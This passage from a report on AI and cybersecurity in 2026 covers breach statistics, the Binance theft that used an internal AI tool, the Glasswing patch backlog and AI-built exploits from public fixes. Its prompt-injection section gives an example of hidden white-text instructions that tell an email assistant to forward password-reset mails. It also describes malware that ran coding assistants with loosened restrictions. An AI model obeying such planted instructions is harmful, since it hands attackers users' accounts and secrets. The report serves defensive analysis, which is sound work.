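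According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, 48% of breaches involved a third party such as a supplier, a 60% increase on the previous year's share. SOCRadar notes that this figure includes flaws in vendors' software as well as attacks through trusted links. Customers have little control over how quickly their suppliers fix problems. Only 23% of the third-party organisations that Verizon studied had fully repaired missing or badly configured multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) on their cloud accounts.

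### How intrusions begin

Verizon's report covers more than 22,000 breaches, most of them from the year to autumn 2025. Attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of cases, up from 20% a year earlier. In 16% they used phishing, in which a deceptive message tricks someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. They used stolen credentials, such as passwords, in 13%. Another 6% began with pretexting, in which the attacker wins someone's trust with an invented story, often by phone.

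Security Point Break (2026) reports that software flaws had never led Verizon's list before, and that the share for stolen credentials fell partly because Verizon began to count pretexting separately. Other investigators get different shares. In this table, deception means phishing by email or phone, plus pretexting in Verizon's figures.

| Cases | Software flaws | Deception | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
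| Breaches worldwide, year to autumn 2025 | 31% | 22% | Verizon |
| Mandiant's investigations, 2025 | 32% | 17% | Kutscher |
| Mandiant's cloud cases, 2025 | 6% | 38% | SecurityWeek |
| Microsoft's investigations, July 2025 to June 2026 | 24% | 23% | Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) |
| Cisco Talos's investigations, July to September 2026 | one third | slightly over one third | Johnson (2026), in *IR trends Q3 2026* |

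The shares depend on which victims call which investigator, and they change quickly. Cisco Talos, a security company's research and response group, had seen phishing in more than half of its cases one quarter earlier, according to its *IR trends Q2 2026* (2026). Microsoft's figure for phishing rose from 7% to 23% in a year. But Microsoft apparently counts other social engineering (manipulating people) separately, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* reports that this other share fell from 15% to 7%. Together the two rose from 22% to 30%, a much smaller increase.

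Outside the cloud, software flaws are almost always the most common or second most common way attackers get in, and their share has been rising, so fixing them should prevent many breaches. But they account for no more than about a third of any of these data sets, and attackers who lose one way in can try another. If developers removed every flaw, and half of the attackers who had relied on one found a different route, Verizon's breach total would fall by only about 15%.

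Some intrusions begin with a simple deception. In the third quarter of 2026, callers posing as IT support talked employees of several companies into opening remote-access sessions. Cisco Talos found no clear evidence that the callers had researched their victims beyond names and email addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Fake IT help desk callers got by on little more than names* (2026). In another case, the victim called a fake support number shown in a browser pop-up.

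One of these calls led to ransomware, which locks up a company's data until it pays. The victim opened the session with Quick Assist, a Microsoft support tool that worked as intended. The attackers then loaded trusted but flawed drivers, the programs that control hardware, to disable the security software. An attack that begins with deception can still depend on software flaws. The attackers brought the flawed drivers with them, so updating the victim's own programs would not have been enough.

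Saxe imagines a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that uses no software flaws. It would persuade people to give up their passwords and card details, use them to pay for more computing power, and run more copies of itself. Saxe expects its spread to depend on how people respond, what controls they have, and how much computing power it can get.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, which North Korea denies. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports the company's account of how the hackers did it.

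The campaign began in June, when an engineer on the team that maintains Binance's wallets, which hold its customers' money, downloaded a program the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the engineer's computer and changed the passwords and keys it might have exposed, but the attackers had learned who else was on the team. In September they approached another employee with a fake job offer, posed as company executives in interviews, and set a coding assignment that contained malware.

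On 20 October the attackers used that employee's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet engineers' machines, one of which had permission to install programs on the company's servers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to install a program that started the withdrawals. They did not have to steal the wallets' keys because Binance's own systems signed the transactions, as a security specialist explains in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026).

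Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, called the use of Binance's own AI tool a new aspect of the attack, since experts more often discuss the AI that hackers might bring. The other steps did not need a language model. According to UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*, Segal listed an infected installation program, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad permissions. He also warned that employees may hesitate to report such an incident if that means admitting they were looking for another job on a work computer.

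Attackers had already used victims' own AI tools to attack them on a smaller scale. In August 2025, malware hidden in tampered programming packages looked for AI coding assistants on infected machines and ran them with loosened restrictions to search for secrets. It leaked about 20,000 files from 225 victims, according to Help Net Security's article on the Microsoft report.

The theft may have involved one software flaw. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* describes a flaw in the AI tool, while The Block mentions only that the attackers used the tool. Fixing that flaw might have slowed the attackers down, but the fake interview and the stolen credentials would still have worked. An AI that reviewed permissions instead of code might have helped more, by flagging that an engineer's computer could install programs on the wallet servers without anyone else's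 approval.

### Prompt injection

An attacker can also manipulate an AI tool by hiding instructions in text it will process, such as an email, a web page or a comment in a program. This is called prompt injection. Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to sort its email. An attacker sends a message containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward every password-reset email to an outside address. If the assistant follows the instruction, the attacker can take over accounts even though the email program has no flaw.

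The problem resembles SQL injection, but developers cannot solve it by sending commands and data separately. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the outside material as one sequence of text, and has to distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. Developers can mark the outside material and train the model to ignore instructions in it, but this only makes the model less likely to follow them.

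Defenders who use AI are exposed to this because their tools have to read what strangers write. An AI that watches for fraud reads the fraudster's messages, and one that searches open-source code for flaws reads comments from anyone who has contributed. An attacker who takes over an AI agent also gains whatever access the agent has to other systems, according to Microsoft findings reported by Infosecurity Magazine.

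In a 2025 competition, hackers made 1.8 million prompt-injection attempts against dozens of AI agents, and more than 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. Even the best model failed 1.5% of the time, according to Protos' *Scammers using AI tools to steal crypto via deepfakes and wallet drainers*. If each attempt independently had a 1.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Newer models may resist better, but an attacker can usually try again at almost no cost. Schneier wrote in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* in April 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone would ever solve prompt injection.

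A more dependable defence is to limit the damage an agent can do after it obeys the wrong person. A company could let the email assistant sort messages but not forward them, or have a person approve every message it sends outside the company. Microsoft (2026) recommends giving AI systems only the access they need, as companies should with employees. Like a browser's sandbox, these limits work even when the model is fooled.

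They also make agents less useful. Schneier imagines a "self-healing network" in which AI agents continuously search a company's software for flaws and repair each one as soon as they find it. Such agents would need permission to change almost everything, so they would be very valuable targets.

### Whether it helps to push attackers towards people

Schneier expects attackers to turn to users and credentials as software improves. He counts even this as progress, since "at least we're pushing attacks up the stack", meaning away from the software and towards the people who use it. A deception has to work on one person at a time, whereas an exploit for a software flaw can work on every machine that has the flaw. The Binance attackers needed several months and a fictitious company, and Binance noticed their first attempt.

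AI is reducing this difference by making deception easier. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft's report describes attackers who can now personalise every phishing message, and AI that removes the clumsy writing and wrong accents that used to give impostors away. A worm like Saxe's would reach many people at once.

Defenders can eliminate some kinds of deception, just as a safer programming language eliminates some kinds of bugs. A hardware security key, a small device that confirms a login, works only at the real website's address, so a fake login page gets nothing it can use. Cisco Talos recommended such keys after it found attackers abusing or bypassing login checks in 65% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026. But a key does not help when an employee logs in properly and then gives a caller control of the screen.

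In Mandiant's figures, email phishing fell to 6% of intrusions in 2025 as automated controls improved, and attackers turned to phone calls, which accounted for 11%.

Schneier also suggests that AI agents could monitor user behavior for signs of an attack, though he is unsure whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. Binance, which already used AI heavily against fraud, credited its systems with stopping 22.9 million scam and phishing attempts from early 2025 to early 2026, according to the OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026). Most of that work protected customers rather than staff. Binance also stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026 before one succeeded. Even if each attack had only a 2% chance of success, 58 attacks would have a 69% chance of producing at least one theft.

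Monitoring can still limit the loss after attackers get in. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* reports that the attackers emptied five wallets of one currency in four minutes and were still taking other currencies nearly four hours after the first withdrawal. Binance has since expanded its AI-based detection of unusual behaviour. A separate system that capped hourly withdrawals could have reduced the loss without having to recognise the deception.

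## From a known flaw to a repaired system

Limiting the damage helps after a break-in, but the more common defence is to repair software flaws. A repair protects a machine only once it is running there. Before that, someone must report the flaw, a maintainer must judge whether it is real and how much it matters (triage), a programmer must write a fix, colleagues must test it, the project must release it, and users must install it. AI now writes reports and fixes quickly, but it has done much less to speed up the steps where a person has to make a decision or risk breaking a working system.

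### Reports waiting for a person

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and researchers early access to its best models for finding flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and publishes a running count of the results. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
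| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Findings that Anthropic or the firms reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports had passed an outside firm's review. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 without that review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Anthropic had also not reported thousands of confirmed findings, which it attributes to limited capacity. It says human review is the step that limits the pace.

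Repairs are slower still. On 22 May the totals were 1,596 findings reported and 97 patched, according to a message in the mailing-list archive of Openwall (2026). Over the next 164 days, reports grew by about 21 a day and patches by about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the remaining 4,458 findings, even if Anthropic sent no more. Reports actually arrived faster than this, because the November total leaves out duplicates and some withdrawn findings, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains. But maintainers will never patch some of these findings, such as mistakes in code that no attacker can reach.

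The security company VulnCheck counts even fewer repairs. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), by a VulnCheck researcher, compares Anthropic's dashboard, which then showed 421 patched flaws, with the ledger that lists each finding separately. The ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a later VulnCheck count of 217 marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. The total, 5,083, is close to the number of reports on the dashboard, so the two sources disagree mainly about repairs. Anthropic had updated the ledger only in occasional batches, which may explain part of the difference. Maintainers had patched about 4% of the reported flaws by the ledger's count and 12% by the dashboard's.

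Garrity also found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings. Maintainers had patched another 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them, so a report that waits months for review may be out of date when it arrives.

AI can cheaply check whether a suspected flaw exists. A Microsoft tool tested on the Linux kernel took about 22 minutes and $3.60 per suspected flaw, according to an editorial in the Times Leader. Judging whether the flaw matters to anyone is harder. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that this judgement is now the bottleneck. Maintainers used to owe outside researchers a quick answer because their findings were scarce. Now that maintainers can run the same models themselves, outside reports are about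 as useful to them as a model's raw output. Valsorda adds that attackers probably face the same bottleneck.

This also weakens the case for keeping reports secret while someone prepares a fix. OpenSSH's developers have several times seen a second researcher independently find a flaw that AI had already identified. Hackaday reports that they now release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

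### Writing and testing fixes

Organisations with paid staff have kept up better than volunteers. Microsoft shipped more than 5,100 security fixes between January and mid-November 2026, or roughly 490 a month, compared with an average of around 100 a month in 2025. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, contained over five times as many patches as usual.

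Even Firefox's well-staffed team now spends 27% of its engineering effort fixing security flaws, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to 何 (2026), in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*. Ajit Varma, who runs Firefox, is fairly optimistic and thinks AI has advanced just fast enough for engineers to fix flaws before criminals use them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in November that the surge in newly found flaws could cause more outages if companies handle it badly.

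AI can write many of the patches, but someone has to review them. In mid-November Mozilla began requiring outside contributors to ask to work on a bug and wait for approval before sending a fix, except on tasks marked as suitable for beginners. It changed the rules because AI-assisted changes that nobody had discussed were taking up too much of the reviewers' time (Root.cz, *Mozilla zpřísnila pravidla pro přispívání do Firefoxu*).

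A hurried fix may also leave part of the flaw in place. Oren Yomtov of Terra Security searched public records for fixes that a later notice described as incomplete or possible to bypass. The share of such fixes had been low and steady for years, but in 2026 it rose about eightfold among open-source projects on GitHub, according to Help Net Security's *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (2026). For example, in March the developers of the webmail program Roundcube tried to stop attackers from making the server fetch pages from private addresses. They blocked those addresses, but the block missed other ways of writing them. Closing the gaps took three more fixes, the last in August.

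Far more people and models now examine fixes, so the eightfold rise does not show that fixes became eight times worse. Yomtov makes a similar point about fixes for flaws that attackers have already used. These fixes later turn out to be broken about four times as often as other fixes from the same vendors, probably because they attract more attention.

### The patch gap

In an open-source program such as Firefox, the patch gap begins when a programmer adds the fix to the public source code, before any user has it. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla restricts access to its reports on fixed flaws until most users have updated. The changed code remains visible, however. Attackers have worked backwards from fixes to find the flaws for decades, though this used to take rare skill and quick work.

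Anthropic measured how much AI has reduced that obstacle. It reports that Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. The first was ready within an hour of the fix becoming public, 18 days before the repaired version of Firefox came out (The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits*). Keeping source code secret does not prevent this. The model also produced 8 exploits from 21 patches to the Windows kernel, whose source is not public, and these gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

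Few attackers had access to Mythos Preview, but anyone can download and run GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. The research group Epoch AI tested it that October. Using only information that was public when each version came out, the model compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The attacker could obtain a file from a user's computer once the user loaded a web page. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive*).

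The $1,000 excludes the more than $100,000 that the researchers first spent on preparation and early tests. A criminal would also have to pay some of that, but only once. Attacks on Chrome failed after similar spending, but Ament and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that a better model or better instructions would also fail. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also needed an unpublished flaw, which Epoch AI reported and Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159.

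Mozilla had already begun to release fixes sooner. Until May it released a major version every four weeks with one scheduled update in between, so finished fixes could wait for weeks. It then moved to weekly updates (Meehan (2026), in *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*). Mozilla also resumed withholding the tests that accompany a fix until users have the update, because a test can reveal how to trigger the flaw.

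Mozilla's next plan relies on attackers usually needing a second flaw to escape Firefox's sandbox. Fixes for both kinds of flaw give hints about both if they become visible in the same week, so Mozilla intends to publish them at different times. An attacker who learns one flaw from a fix would then have to find the other unaided. According to Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, Mozilla has set no date, and Bobby Holley says several development processes would have to change together. Mozilla does not want the scheme to delay repairs.

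Weekly updates alone are too slow to close the gap. A fix added to the code at a random time waits an average of three and a half days for the next weekly release, and browsers also need several days of testing. GLM 5.3 had at most 48 hours to attack each Firefox version, and its fastest attack took 12 hours.

### Installing the fix

Firefox can update itself on most home computers, but a company's servers need more care. In October OpenAI reported a flaw dating from 2014 in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. PHP's developers quickly issued a patch, but some organisations, including US federal agencies, were slow to install it. Manoj Nair, of the security company Snyk, calls the patch "the easy part" in IT Brew's *PHP raises questions on how (and when) to patch*. A company first has to find every system that contains PHP, then test that everything depending on those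 systems still works and check that no attacker got in before the repair.

Sometimes a patch is ready but the business refuses to install it. Kunal Modasiya of Qualys, which sells patch-management tools, says in Help Net Security's *Patching and preventing issues* (2026) that applications that earn money are often the hardest to stop for an update. Managers also remember patches that took a system down for longer than planned. AI can speed up the testing, but someone still has to accept the risk of installing the patch.

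The Times Leader cites a study in which companies fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using in 2025, and adds that many organisations still take 30 to 60 days to fix critical flaws. Faster releases make little difference to these organisations. If a fix waits five days for release and another 30 for installation, releasing it immediately shortens the exposure by only a seventh. Attackers can move much faster. In a 2026 campaign against recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program, an attacker using hundreds of AI agents broke into the first real system in under four hours, and eventually into at least 440.

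Some software never gets a fix. By November, maintainers had not acknowledged 1,452 of Anthropic's reports, or 29%. Some maintainers had only just received them, but other projects may have no active maintainer. Many connected devices, such as cameras and refrigerators, have no team that writes updates, and some cannot receive them. Getting better at finding flaws in these devices helps attackers more than owners, unless the owners disconnect or replace them.

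### How many flaws attackers use

Most unrepaired flaws do their owners no harm. According to Hackaday, only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 CVE entries in 2026 up to early November were on the list of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. That is 0.2%, the same share Google's threat researchers found for the first half of the year. VulnCheck's figure is about 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026).

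VulnCheck's share is seven times as high, and all three figures omit undetected attacks. VulnCheck's share has stayed near 1.4% while the number of published flaws has more than doubled, so the number of flaws attackers exploit should have roughly doubled too, from some 670 in 2025 to about 1,400 by mid-November 2026.

A low share helps defenders decide what to repair first, and CISA's list is a sensible place to start. But CISA adds a flaw only after somebody has exploited it. In November, when it listed an OpenSSH flaw that let strangers into some Linux systems, it gave federal agencies three days to patch. Attackers were already exploiting the flaw. Organisations that wait for the list before patching are protected only against later attacks.

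### A queue with attackers in it

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models the race between repairs and attacks mathematically. Each flaw that the defender discovers joins a repair queue, whereas Anderson's model of two searchers had no backlog. Developers create flaws at rate *γ*, and the defender can repair them at rate *μ*. The defender discovers each flaw at rate *δ*, so discovery takes 1/*δ* on average. The spare repair capacity, *μ* − *γ*, must be positive, or the queue grows without limit.

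While a flaw remains unrepaired, each active attacker draws in others at rate *λ*, and uses the flaw and leaves at rate *θ*, so the number of attackers grows at rate *κ* = *λ* − *θ*. After time *t*, an unrepaired flaw has on the order of e^(*κt*) attackers. The chance that a flaw is still unrepaired shrinks roughly as e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the smaller of *δ* and *μ* − *γ*. The expected number of exploits depends on the product of these two quantities summed over time, which is finite only if *r* is larger than *κ*. The discovery rate *δ* and the spare repair capacity *μ* − *γ* must therefore both exceed *κ*. If the slower one is below *κ*, improving the faster one does not make the expected number of exploits finite.

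In an example by Cosandal and colleagues, with all rates per week, the defender discovers flaws at a rate of 0.25 and has spare repair capacity of 0.20, while the number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15. Each flaw is then exploited 34 times on average. If AI doubles the defender's speed at discovery and repair, and also doubles the rate at which attackers gather, discovery rises to 0.50 and spare capacity to 1.20. But attacker growth rises to 0.55, because attackers leave no faster than before. Attacker growth now exceeds the discovery rate, so the expected number of exploits has no upper limit.

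That result depends on holding the leaving rate fixed. If attackers also finished and left twice as fast, the same formula would give about 6.6 exploits per flaw, fewer than before. If only the defender became twice as fast, it would give fewer than one. The "infinite" average comes from rare flaws that stay unrepaired for very long while attackers keep multiplying, which no real population of attackers can do forever. In a second version of the model, attackers gradually lose interest, and the average stays finite.

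The model also assumes that flaws reach the queue only as fast as developers create them. Glasswing reported old flaws that had accumulated, and in 2026 its reports arrived about seven times as fast as maintainers patched them. The model is still a useful guide to where effort should go. In the model, a defender with a fixed budget does best when it finds flaws exactly as fast as its spare repair capacity can fix them. For an open-source project with hundreds of reported flaws still unrepaired, this favours spending the next dollar on repair rather than discovery.

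### Schneier's five unknowns

In his April 2026 essay on "instant software", meaning programs that AI writes on demand and users may soon delete, Schneier set out an openly optimistic view of how the contest might end. He named five things that nobody yet knew:

1. How well AI will find flaws in commercial programs whose source code is secret. He expected it to do so soon. Anthropic's Windows result points that way, although the model there started from patches that showed where to look.
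2. How good AI will become at writing secure code. Coding agents were still copying nearby flaws in November.
3. How quickly AI can produce reliable updates, and how quickly customers will install them. Schneier was less confident about repair than about discovery, because a repair requires a wider understanding of the program and more testing. The year's record bears him out.
4. How plentiful and how subtle the remaining flaws are, and how far attackers cooperate.
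5. Whether attackers can manipulate the AI systems that defenders rely on, for example by prompt injection. He called this one "a biggie".

He concluded that defenders will have the advantage in new software. Its developers can use AI to search it for flaws before release, and an attacker usually cannot obtain the code of a program written for one office. Such programs also differ from one another, so an exploit for one rarely works on the next. Exceptions include instant software that stays in use for years or ends up in shared libraries that anyone can study.

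Schneier expects attackers to concentrate on legacy software whose flaws defenders can find but not reliably repair. He is especially worried about industrial equipment in power grids, refineries and pipelines. As a fallback, he suggests an AI system that inspects incoming traffic and blocks attacks before they reach the flawed program.

Schneier's division between new and legacy software fits the evidence only if "legacy" means software that nobody updates. Firefox contains decades-old code but gets a release every week, while a camera sold this year may never get an update. The PHP flaw is a third case, in which the maintainers acted quickly but their users did not. AI-written programs could also go without updates if the people who asked for them forget that they are running.

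### Provos and the limits of patching

Niels Provos, who introduced the OpenBSD flaw that stayed hidden for 27 years, thinks defenders cannot win by patching faster, because the discovery of flaws now grows with spending on AI while the capacity to absorb patches does not. He says most security chiefs he has talked to already know this. They usually lack budget, executive attention and engineers rather than analysis. For a decade, most of these engineers went to a few large technology companies. An executive without such engineers can still buy a scanning service and keep a queue of repairs, but takes the blame when something goes wrong.

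Provos prefers to limit what an attacker can do after finding any flaw, using machine-enforced rules that apply everywhere without a person having to judge each case. He recommends three measures above all: hardware keys for logging in, servers that cannot contact outside addresses without permission, and computers that run only approved programs. Restricting outside connections would have made even unpatched servers much less useful to attackers in December 2021, when they exploited a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library. In the attacks that mattered, Provos writes, the compromised server had to fetch more code from outside.

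By his own analysis of published breaches, the three limits together would have hindered about 65% of them. Some of those attacks might still have succeeded, and companies do not publish every breach. A rule that allows only approved programs would not have stopped the fake support callers from using Microsoft's Quick Assist at a company that had approved it. The second limit does little for a home user caught in Firefox's patch gap, because a browser has to contact arbitrary addresses to be useful.

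Provos thinks AI has removed much of the cost, because one engineer with AI can now do most of the work that used to need several senior specialists. That would solve the shortage of engineers, but executives would still give security too little attention. Google introduced hardware keys around 2010 and has reported no successful phishing of an employee's login since. Most companies still use passwords, because replacing them would disrupt older systems that depend on them. A company that will not stop a profitable application to install a finished patch has the same reason to put off replacing passwords, however cheap the engineering becomes.
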